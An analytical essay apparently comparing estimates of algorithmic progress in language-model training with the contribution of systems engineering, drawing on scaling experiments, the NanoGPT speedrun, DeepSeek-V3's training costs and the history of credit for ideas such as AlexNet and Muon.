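Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older or alternative one, and measured how many more operations the model needed to reach the same loss. It needed 1.87 times as many when it normalised each layer's output instead of its input, 1.67 times as many with the optimiser SGD instead of AdamW, and 1.44 times as many with an older way of encoding word positions. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

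If these gains were independent, they would multiply. The product of the individual estimates, including the one for the switch from an LSTM, was a gain of 21.7×, but the modern transformer was only 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the original. The old part looks especially bad because everything around it was designed for the new one. People who multiply speedups from separate engineering papers risk overestimating the total gain in the same way.

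Even with published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers, the total at this small scale came to about 76×. That is far below 22,000, so the researchers tested whether some gains grow with compute. They trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the results to a power law:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have on this text. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the transformer's advantage as a function of the LSTM's compute:

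gain ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore nearly doubles the advantage (10^0.28 is about 1.9). A gain like this keeps growing as compute increases, for years after the invention, even without further inventions.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and data. Under the rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times more compute would use about 5.4 times more parameters and 1.9 times more tokens. The 2022 Chinchilla paper recommended increasing both roughly threefold. The two rules do about equally well at moderate scale but diverge in larger runs.

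Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023, the gains are:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the total on this reckoning.

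The reconstructed total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but this understates the gap because the 3,360 covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000 starts in 2014. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give more than 90,000, about 28 times the total from the experiments.

The extrapolation also spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, from the largest LSTM experiments to 2023, so a small error in the exponents causes a large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is more robust than the total.

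Gundlach and colleagues say they did not measure the effects of FlashAttention or of splitting a model across many chips. But their result implies that engineering played an indirect role. The transformer's efficiency advantage was 7.9× at one of the easier targets in their experiments and 352× at the scale of 2023. To get the larger advantage, developers had to run transformers with far more computation. Money, faster chips, and the engineers who got the chips to work together made that possible, but the efficiency estimates attribute the whole increase to the transformer.

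### Ten times a year?

Anson Ho, the first author of the 22,000-fold study, has since criticised both studies in an article for Epoch AI. Ho objects mainly to the later study's extrapolation, because the way gains depend on scale may change with scale. That study also has no experiments on data quality or on anything after pretraining. Ho faults the 2024 study for assuming that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that dropping this assumption could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

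Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. This estimate includes gains from data and post-training. Ho notes that the rate looks strange, because it implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which are almost six years apart but have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the difference.

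In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models, combining a recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public collection of text from each year. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12.0× gain and the newest recipe a 3.7× gain. Those text collections may matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text.

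Other estimates measure catch-up progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model has needed to match an existing ability. Matching an ability is easier than reaching it for the first time.

| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
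| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | recent years | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× for the next year |

(The range for Gundlach and colleagues is the 485 to 35,860 from above, spread over eleven years.)

All of these estimates count operations, so the disagreement between 1.6 and 60 is about algorithms and data. Doubling a laboratory's utilisation would not change any row.

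Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of model design was probably to make larger amounts of compute usable, since gradients explode and memory runs out as training runs grow. They count FlashAttention and stability fixes toward this. Their experiment couldn't measure this effect, because small models run into few of these problems.

### The gain from mixtures of experts

The estimates for mixtures of experts show how uncertain a single entry in these totals can be. Gundlach and colleagues took a figure of 2× from earlier studies because the routing is hard to reproduce in tiny models. Steven Byrnes started with the same figure but moved towards 3× after a commenter pointed to refinements in DeepSeek-V3.

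Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the true figure is higher and rises with compute. It cites one study estimating a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another estimating 20× at 10²⁰. These estimates conflict sharply, since the second is larger at a hundredth of the compute, but both studies find that the gain grows with scale. If 7× is right, the 3,360 becomes about 11,800.

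These figures still count only operations, but developers pay for chip time. If a mixture of experts needs half as many operations as a dense model but runs at 25% utilisation instead of 50%, it costs the same to train. A gap that large is plausible, since Beam ran at 21% and ByteDance's dense models at 55%. How much a mixture of experts saves in practice therefore depends on how well engineers speed up the routing and communication between experts.

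### Racing against the clock

Measuring training time as well as operations can show what engineering contributes. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, allows both measurements. Contributors use eight H100s and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, with a model that uses at most about 124 million parameters per token. They can change almost anything else, including the optimiser and the kernels, and every record comes with its code.

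Andrej Karpathy's 2024 program for reproducing GPT-2 took 45 minutes to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that 36 people had set 77 speed records by March 2026, cutting the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

Hans Gundlach estimated how many operations each record used and compared those counts with the record times. Almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations. Non-FLOP gains, which save time without removing operations, contributed about 1.1× between 2024 and 2026, or about 3% of the total speedup on a log scale.

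This is the most direct evidence against the claim that engineering contributes a lot, but it has limits that Gundlach acknowledges. Karpathy's program already used FlashAttention and fused kernels, so earlier engineering had taken most of the available gain before the competition began. Gundlach roughly estimates a further 2.25× gain for 2019 to 2024 from the cost of reproducing GPT-2, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include almost no gain.

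The speedrun's models are also tiny. They train on eight chips in one server, so they need no network between servers, and a run of a few minutes rarely loses a chip or needs to save a checkpoint. Much of the engineering for frontier models deals with problems that the speedrun doesn't have. Gundlach also says that a lot of systems work enables larger models more than it makes existing ones cheaper. The gap between time and operations was already wider on the competition's second track, which trains models of around 350 million parameters.

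The estimated gain from engineering can change by an order of magnitude depending on the starting point. METR also cites an estimate by Whitfill that training to GPT-2's level has become 707 times faster on fixed hardware since 2019, including the gains from BF16 and FlashAttention. In both analyses, METR estimates that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 each year. Over seven years, that compounds to 27–41×, which leaves roughly 17–26× for engineering, compared with about 2.5× from multiplying Gundlach's two figures.

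Part of the difference comes from how improvements are classified. When hardware is held fixed, the gain from moving to a shorter number format counts as engineering. Gundlach first removes growth in peak speed per dollar, which includes the higher peak speeds chips reach with shorter formats, so some of that gain counts as hardware.

An older estimate is closer to Gundlach's. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, written about four years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, estimated that the chip time needed to train a model of that level had fallen by a factor of 413. Better use of the hardware accounted for only a factor of 2.5, or about 15% of the improvement on a log scale. The 2.5× figure is a judgment based on published results, and nobody retrained GPT-3 to check it.

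### Engineering counted as compute

Direct estimates may miss most of the contribution if engineers spend much of their time preventing losses. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this argument by sorting progress into five categories: improvements to the core learning method, changes that make long texts practical to process, better data, changes such as reinforcement learning that don't translate well into efficiency, and "optimizations". The last category covers kernels, parallelism and number formats, and is closest to what this report calls systems engineering.

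Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core method have been worth less than 10× since 2018. Optimisations take a great deal of work, but an outsider sees little change because a company's utilisation stays about the same from year to year while its models get bigger. The outsider would conclude that the company's compute had grown but its methods had not improved.

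Byrnes's example of a company that drops from 60% to 40% utilisation after buying more chips, then recovers, shows how this happens. Suppose it doubles its cluster:

| Stage | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent chips at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| After the purchase | 20,000 | 40% | 8,000 |
| After the engineers' fixes | 20,000 | 60% | 12,000 |

The company can now do twice as many operations per day as before. An estimate of its compute based on the size of its models and their training data will already include that doubling. Multiplying it by a separate 1.5× for engineering would give a threefold increase, equivalent to 18,000 chips at full speed, but the company has only 12,000.

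Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this mistake in a 2025 essay. Amodei guessed that progress cuts the cost of a given level of ability by about 4× a year, which compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. Even if progress was slower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's view implies at least 3,000×, far more than the known algorithmic improvements can explain. Byrnes concludes that much of the gain must come from optimisation work already included in the growth in compute.

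Whether this is double counting depends on what one multiplies by the 4×. Amodei's examples are in dollars, such as reaching the same score for $5 million instead of $10 million, and his essay mentions hardware and ways of running a model more efficiently on it, so the 4× should be multiplied by the growth in spending. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4× a year, which gives a total of about 10× a year. Epoch AI puts the growth in frontier training compute at 5× a year since 2020. Multiplying that by 4 gives 20×, which is twice as high because it counts cheaper operations twice. The periods don't match exactly, but the error is large either way. Amodei's number is consistent on its own terms and leads to double counting only when combined with a count of operations.

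Counting the engineers' work under compute gives the right total but doesn't show how much that work contributed. In the example, doubling its chips would have given the company only a third more useful compute if nobody had fixed the software, and the fixes raised that gain to a full doubling.

This also weakens Byrnes's argument that optimisation has a ceiling. A fixed cluster does have one, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. Byrnes guesses that engineers might gain 20× over a hasty first version and perhaps 3× over one that people have already improved for months. But suppose each doubling of the cluster would cut utilisation by a third without new engineering. After five doublings, the company would have 32 times as many chips but only 4.2 times as much useful compute. Engineers who kept utilisation at 60% throughout would have contributed a factor of 7.6, and that factor would keep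 growing with the cluster.

The loss of a third per doubling is hypothetical, and a real company would probably stop buying chips it couldn't use. But similar losses do occur. On Meta's 98,000 GPUs, ordinary recovery from failures left only 44% of the time for useful training, and a new layout raised that to 80%.

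## What a frontier model would cost without this engineering

A company whose engineers stopped maintaining and improving its cluster would still train models, but the models would cost more or be smaller. The added cost depends on what one assumes would replace the missing work.

One way to estimate the cost is to keep today's chips and model and remove only the newer software. This isolates the engineers' work but exaggerates the loss, because chip makers designed the chips around that software. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second in BF16 but only 67 trillion in FP32, and NVIDIA probably wouldn't have built it that way if nobody had known how to train in lower-precision formats.

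One can also compare what a model costs today with what its developers paid for it years ago. The original costs are sometimes on record, but the difference reflects cheaper chips, better data and better learning methods as well as engineering.

Another approach is to consider what a developer would have built with the same money without this engineering. Few developers would pay ten times as much for the same model. Most would train a smaller one or choose a design that suited the software they had, and would end up with a somewhat worse model. This comparison is the most relevant to the pace of AI progress and the hardest to measure.

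### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's estimate that this took 32 TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. In January 2026, Karpathy's training program nanochat beat GPT-2's combined score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

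The $73 excludes the cost of programmers' labour. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour, about the cost of 34 nanochat runs. At that rate, a 1% saving pays for itself only if developers spend at least $250,000 on the runs that use it.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests how the 600 might divide up:

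6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (better data) = 600

The factor of 6 comes from a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. The factor of 8 is a guess based on the training data, since GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit and nanochat learned from a curated set of educational texts. Byrnes offers the split as a sanity check and didn't measure the factors.

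The run records allow a rough estimate of utilisation. Documentation for nanochat on the site Mintlify lists 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations for the $73 run, which implies 50% utilisation. OpenAI's 32 chips could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in their week at peak speed. The number they actually did depends on how many passes OpenAI made over its training text, which it never reported. Ten passes, or about 100 billion tokens, would have taken 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or 11% utilisation. Twenty passes would double both the operations and the utilisation.

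Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, breaks down a shorter stretch of the same decline into factors. Karpathy's 2024 replication of GPT-2 cost $672, about 74 times less than a 2019 cost of $50,000. Dividing out a hardware gain of roughly 10× and a threefold cut in the number of operations leaves 2.5×, or 2.25× with the more exact hardware gain of 11×.

That hardware gain assumes an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice the BF16 peak. If the replication ran in BF16, the gain from hardware was only 5.5× and the remainder doubles:

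| Estimate | Cheaper peak speed | Fewer operations | Engineering and anything left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2019–2026 | 6× | 40× | 2.5× | 600× |
| Run records, ten passes | 6.3× | 21× | 4.5× | 590× |
| Run records, twenty passes | 6.3× | 42× | 2.3× | 590× |
| Gundlach, 2019–2024 | 11× | 3× | 2.25× | 74× |
| Gundlach, with the BF16 peak | 5.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 74× |

Engineering therefore accounts for a factor of 2 to 5 in this case, and most of that range comes from two accounting choices. Some published accounts report that GPT-2 was trained for 100 passes over its training data, but the chips could not have done that many operations in a week.

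Nanochat has kept getting cheaper to train. RepoPilot, an automated summary of its code, lists a record training time of 1.65 hours from March 2026, which would cost about $40 at the hourly price of the $73 run. The record that introduced FP8 took 2.91 hours, only 4% less time than that run, although FP8 doubles the chip's peak speed.

### Old code on a new chip

Schwartz, an engineer at the AI company Imbue, measured what software alone does on a fixed chip. Schwartz trained the smallest GPT-2 on a single H100, starting from plain FP32 code and adding one improvement at a time:

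| Change | Tokens per second | Gain from this change | Share of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FP32 code, 1,024 tokens per step | 27,026 | – | 2.3% |
| BF16 | 42,871 | 1.59× | 3.7% |
| FlashAttention | 48,154 | 1.12× | 4.2% |
| Automatic compilation into fused kernels | 55,271 | 1.15× | 4.8% |
| Fused optimiser | 78,750 | 1.42× | 6.8% |
| About 65,000 tokens per step | 350,000 | 4.4× | 30% |

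The whole sequence made training 13 times faster. Code that developers had to invent sped it up 2.9 times, and bigger batches, which any competent team would have used in 2019, sped it up another 4.4 times.

The measured speedup from each change also depends on the order in which the changes are added. BF16 gave only a 1.59× speedup when Schwartz added it first, because with such small batches the chip spent most of its time waiting. But the final version does about 299 trillion useful operations per second, which is 4.5 times the chip's FP32 peak, so switching it back to plain FP32 would make training at least 4.5 times slower.

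Parker Whitfill estimates that training to GPT-2's level has become 707 times faster, also with the chip held fixed. METR lists this alongside Gundlach's cost reduction of about 75×, but dividing out the 11× from hardware leaves only about 7×. That 7× covers progress up to Karpathy's 2024 program, and speedrun contributors have since made training 31 times faster, for a total of about 210×. If Whitfill's figure includes that later progress, as METR's wording suggests, it should be compared with the 210×. Using the BF16 peak for the hardware gain raises the 210× to about 420×. The remaining factor of 1.7 between 420× and 707× is smaller than the uncertainty about how many operations GPT-2 took.

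The improvement measured across large runs is much smaller than the improvement over plain code, because nobody starts a large run with plain code. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's post, lists published utilisation figures of 30% on a single chip in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, 55% for ByteDance's system in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The commenter concluded that systems work had gained about 2×, rather than the 20× Byrnes had allowed for. Byrnes accepted the data, and they fit the argument that engineers' work mostly offsets the losses from growing clusters.

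### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to a natural experiment. US export controls had led NVIDIA to make the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million GPU-hours for the full training, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining. At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. According to the report, this excludes earlier research and trial runs. Sceptics cited in *How DeepSeek Did It*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, say it also excludes salaries, data and failed runs. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the company's total spending on hardware above $500 million, about 90 times the reported cost. DeepSeek and its parent fund also used that hardware for research, serving and trading,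 so the two figures are not interchangeable.

As the rent for one final run, the figure is credible. Epoch AI calculated that pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which implies 23% utilisation, and remarked that the puzzle was why the run had cost so much. (The 23% assumes a slower version of the H800. With the H100's peak speed it would be about 17%.)

Communication explains much of the low utilisation. Each token's data had to reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that sending all of this data over the network between servers would have taken 11 days. Returning the results and repeating the traffic for the backward pass could have pushed the total beyond 55 days, the length of the whole run. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to at most four servers, moved as much traffic as possible onto the faster links inside them, and ran the rest at the same time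 as computation. They reported that before this overlap, communication took about as long as computation.

Llama 3-70B, a dense model, took about twice as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3 and performed markedly worse. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation for its larger Llama 3 model, which is 376–425 trillion useful operations per second on an H100. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 343 trillion, even with FP8. So DeepSeek's engineers kept a very sparse model from running far slower than a dense one, but they didn't get more arithmetic out of each chip than Meta's did.

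Without the overlap, pretraining the sparse model might have taken twice as long and cost $10.7 million. At 40% utilisation and the same rent, Llama 3-70B would have cost about $8.8 million, so the sparse model would have been more expensive despite using half the operations.

Explanations for the low cost differ. DeepSeek credits "meticulous engineering optimizations". *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, also from DeepLearning.AI, quotes that phrase and suggests that the company's refinement of mixtures of experts was probably a key factor. Epoch AI attributes the advantage over Llama to algorithmic progress. None of them estimates engineering's share, which can't be calculated from this case because DeepSeek never trained the same model without the engineering. The case also may not show what other laboratories lacked, since Patel and colleagues say that leading US laboratories had been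 training in FP8 for some time.

### Removing one technique at a time

Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish what a training run costs. If the chip costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 and Gemini have kept growing 2.4-fold a year since 2023, the equivalent cost is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

Reinforcement learning now makes up a much larger share of training costs. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on it to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. Training Beam took about 3.2 million GPU-hours for pretraining and up to 7.1 million for reinforcement learning, which would cost about $13 million and up to $28 million at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour.

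For an illustration of what engineering saves, take a pretraining run on a sparse model with these properties, all of them assumptions:

- It needs 10²⁶ operations, about 30 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.
- It uses 100,000 chips that rent for $4 an hour each.
- Each chip does 800 trillion useful operations per second, which lies between Beam's 470 and the 1,233 in NVIDIA's tuned benchmark.
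- Its goodput is 80%, as in Meta's test on 98,000 GPUs.
- Matrix multiplications in FP8 take 45% of the running time.

The run lasts 18 days and costs about $174 million. The table takes away one technique at a time and leaves the others in place:

| Technique removed | What replaces it | Slowdown | Cost | Basis for the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | BF16 | 1.45× | $252 million | Matrix multiplications take twice as long |
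| Fused attention kernels | Separate operations | 1.4–2.8× | $243–486 million | Dao's tests with texts of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens |
| Overlapped expert traffic | Sending data, then calculating | 2× | $347 million | DeepSeek-V3's ratio of communication to computation |
| Partial restarts | Restarting all the chips after a failure | 1.8× | $316 million | Goodput of 44% in place of 80% |
| A working mixture of experts | A dense model | 1.3–1.9× | $223–335 million | 2–3 times the operations, on better-used chips |

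The last row assumes that matrix multiplication takes 70% of the time in a dense model, as NVIDIA measured for the largest Llama 3 model. The dense model therefore does about 1.6 times as much useful arithmetic per second, which offsets part of the extra operations.

Multiplying the five slowdowns, which gives 9 to 28 times the cost, or $1.6 billion to $4.9 billion, overstates the total because the gains are not independent. Suppose a run does 100 hours of arithmetic and, at the same time, 100 hours of expert traffic. It would take 200 hours without the overlap, 145 without FP8, and 245 without either. That is 2.45 times as long, while the product of the two slowdowns is 2.9. A dense model also has no expert traffic, so losing the overlap would not slow it down.

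A more careful estimate starts from a dense model and applies the slowdowns one at a time. If the original run takes 100 units of time, a dense model with twice the operations takes 129. Going back to BF16 raises that to 219, and giving up fused kernels and partial restarts raises it to about 560. With the less favourable figures, the total is about 1,670. The run would then cost between $1 billion and $3 billion and last 100 to 300 days. These totals are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, because the slowdowns come from different models and chips.

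Hardly anyone would pay for that run. A developer with $174 million and the older software would train a smaller model instead, equivalent to cutting the original run's compute 6- to 17-fold. Frontier training compute has been growing about 5-fold a year, which would put the developer one to two years behind on compute. The delay might be shorter, because a smaller cluster breaks down less often and the developer could choose a design better suited to the older software.

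### Expensive or impossible

The table includes only techniques that have a slower substitute, but some techniques have none. DeepSeek-V3's training state would fill more than 130 H100s, so the model could not be trained at any price without software to divide it among chips. More money also could not replace a memory-saving attention kernel for very long texts, or rescue a run whose loss spikes and never comes back down. DeepSeek reports that V3 had no such spike and no rollbacks. If it had lost the run, the $5.6 million would have been wasted.

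Some techniques move from one group to the other as clusters grow. Recovery from failures is the clearest case. If failures arrive at random, the average time needed to finish a stretch of work and save it is

(M + R) × (e^(T/M) − 1)

where M is the average time between failures, R is the time to restart, and T is the length of the stretch. On 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes, 10-minute restarts and a checkpoint every 33 minutes, each stretch takes about 147 minutes, so the run makes progress 22% of the time. Doubling the cluster halves M to 9 minutes. Each stretch then takes about 12 hours, and the share falls below 5%.

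The larger cluster would do less than half as much useful work as the smaller one, at twice the rent. Saving more often and restarting only the group of chips that failed would each help a great deal, but both require engineering. A developer without either method could still train on 10,000 chips, where the same formula gives a loss of about 14%, and might not notice the lack of them.

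## Why published histories credit named ideas

A large training run would cost several times more without its engineering, yet the milestones in most histories of AI are named ideas, such as the transformer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed an earlier milestone, AlexNet, in a 2022 forum post, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*. This neural network from the University of Toronto won the 2012 ImageNet contest for recognising photographs. Hardly any leading computer vision papers used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

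Karpathy points out that AlexNet's design and training method would have looked familiar to Yann LeCun, who trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989. Most of what had changed was outside the network, so Karpathy is inclined to credit the thousands of engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger. He would also credit the people behind Google Image Search, which supplied draft labels for the training photographs; Amazon Mechanical Turk, where paid workers cleaned up the labels; and CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running general programs on GPUs. He credits Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet, with the "final assembly". Karpathy calls the small improvements behind such results the "dark matter" of progress.

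One reply to the post gives an older example. James Watt's improved steam engine lost pressure because its piston fitted the cylinder badly. John Wilkinson fixed this by adapting a technique for boring cannon to make the cylinders.

### How well the AlexNet case holds up

If infrastructure deserves most of the credit, old methods should do nearly as well as new ones once they have modern hardware and data. Karpathy tried something like this by rebuilding LeCun's digit reader. The copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days for the original, and misread 4.1% of the test digits. Seven times more training data alone cut the error to 2.7%, newer training methods alone cut it to 1.6%, and both together cut it to 1.25%. On this small task, ideas helped more than data. The newer methods also needed about four times as much training, which would have been a burden in 1989.

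*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, dates CUDA to 2007 and the completion of ImageNet to 2009. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, and for two years the best entries improved only marginally, although anyone could have used the same chips and photographs as AlexNet. So combining them was probably harder than it sounds, but another group might have done it soon afterward. DanNet, a network that a Swiss group trained on GPUs, won four image contests in 2011, though on smaller datasets.

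Assembling AlexNet was itself largely engineering. Krizhevsky had already written GPU code for an earlier network, and he extended it to run on several chips. AlexNet was too big for one GPU's memory, so he split it across two in a computer in a bedroom at his family's home, then spent a year adjusting and retraining it. Hinton told the Computer History Museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, "Alex made it work, and I got the Nobel Prize." Still, Krizhevsky did receive public credit, since the network bears his name.

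Karpathy's list also covers much more than systems engineering. Chips and disks are hardware, labelled photographs are data, and only CUDA and Krizhevsky's code are clearly work that makes a given method run faster. Even if Karpathy is right about AlexNet, most of the uncredited people would be chip designers and data workers.

### Telling an idea from engineering

Judging whether histories favour ideas over engineering requires a way to tell the two apart. Possible tests are whether a technique changes what is computed, whether its gain carries over to larger models, and whether it would help on ideal hardware, which moves data instantly and is limited only by the number of operations.

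| Technique | Changes what is computed? | Helps on ideal hardware? | Carries over to larger scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | Yes | Yes, and its lead over the LSTM grows |
| FlashAttention | No, apart from rounding | No, it adds operations | Yes, with a new kernel for each chip |
| Latent attention | Yes | No | Yes, and it saves most on long texts |
| Muon | Yes, the training updates | Yes | Yes, but estimates of the gain differ |

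The transformer counts as an algorithmic idea rather than engineering, even though its designers wanted a model that suits GPUs by processing all the tokens of a text in parallel. An LSTM has to process them in order. The transformer also needs fewer operations than an LSTM to reach the same loss, so it would be an improvement even on hardware that didn't favor parallel processing.

Latent attention is harder to classify as an idea or as engineering. It changes what the model computes, which makes it an idea by that standard. But developers use it because the KV cache takes up so much memory. With unlimited fast memory, they could keep full keys and values for every head, and latent attention would have little point. People can include or exclude it, along with other kinds of compressed attention, depending on how large a total they want for engineering, and I don't see a neutral way to choose.

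Whether a gain carries over to larger models is better as a test of importance. It doesn't separate ideas from engineering, since FlashAttention passes as easily as the transformer.

FlashAttention counts as engineering by the other two tests, but it has a name and a paper, and most surveys of efficient attention include it. This suggests that histories may favour named work over unnamed work, rather than ideas over engineering.

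### Muon

The optimiser Adam treats all the parameters as one long list, while Muon treats each matrix as a unit. Muon keeps a running average of each matrix's gradient, which is usually much stronger in some directions than in others. It finds the nearest matrix that has equal strength in every direction and subtracts a small multiple of that from the weights.

An exact calculation of that matrix would be slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates it with a polynomial, which needs only matrix multiplications. A simple polynomial of this kind is

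new strength = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

where x is the strength of the update in one direction. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.83 after one round and 1.00 after two. A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, and is also about 1.00 after five rounds. The idea is to equalise the directions, and the polynomial is engineering that makes the idea affordable.

Keller Jordan and others developed the Muon optimizer in 2024 for the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin et al., 2024) reports that a model trained with it learns over 30% more from the same data, while the running time rises by less than 3%. *MuonAll* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Muon work on larger models by adding weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and adjusting the size of the updates for each parameter. The company then trained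 a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Frontier developers now use Muon widely. The models in *DeepSeek-V4* use it for most of their parameters, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* applies it separately to each attention head's query weights, which worked better than treating all the heads as one matrix. The developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3, two other large Chinese models, found the same advantage.

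Estimates of Muon's gain over Adam vary a lot. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon is about twice as efficient in pretraining. Online notes titled *Muon* attribute to Wen and colleagues (2025) a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that, on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, Muon matched or beat AdamW, a common version of Adam, at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. Larger batches let developers divide each step among more chips, so part of Muon's value at scale is a systems benefit.

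It isn't clear that Muon works because of its treatment of matrices, the idea credited for its success. In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built an optimiser called Kaon that lacks Muon's coherent geometry, and it performed just as well. They attribute Muon's success to step sizes that happen to be close to optimal. If they are right, a history that credits the treatment of matrices would be wrong about why Muon works.

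### Why names attract credit

A named idea is easy to refer to. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, used machine learning to find physics papers that mention a discovery by name without citing the paper that introduced it. These hidden citations were about as common as ordinary ones. A paper can receive them only if experts associate a catchphrase with that paper alone, as they associate "quantum discord" with a paper from 2001. The original papers had 2.5 authors on average when the catchphrase was a person's name and 72 when it was not. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns in computer science, although the texts they studied end in January 2019.

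This is some evidence that credit goes more easily to work by a few people, and large engineering efforts rarely have only two or three authors. But the 72 is an average that includes huge physics experiments, which have plenty of catchphrases, so it doesn't show that long author lists prevent credit.

Meng and colleagues also found that papers introducing tools or databases often appear in the reference list without a mention in the text. For example, a researcher might cite a software package to support a general concept without saying that it is a package. Engineering work could therefore be cited often and still be missing from the prose that historians read.

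Steven Shapin describes a similar pattern in *The Invisible Technician* (1989). Paid assistants did much of the experimental work in Robert Boyle's seventeenth-century laboratory, but Boyle seldom named them. Shapin explains this partly by social standing, since a gentleman's word could vouch for a result and a servant's could not. The parallel with AI is loose, because technical reports usually list engineers as authors, but readers can't tell who did what from a list of hundreds of names.

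Engineering also goes out of date. FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on NVIDIA's B200, while the transformer is still in use after nine years. Engineering that lasts tends to be hidden inside a library. DanNet's developers needed detailed knowledge of how GPUs work, most of which software packages now handle. One speedrun contributor set a new record, a 30% speedup, by switching to FlexAttention, a new attention tool in PyTorch. METR classified this as a shallow contribution because most of the sophistication was in the library, whereas it classified Muon as a breakthrough.

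Those labels make sense as judgments of the contributors, but they would be a misleading guide to where the speed came from. Shallow and moderate changes produced about 21× of the 31× total speedup. Ideas imported from elsewhere gave 6.7×, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented for the speedrun, including Muon, only 1.6×.

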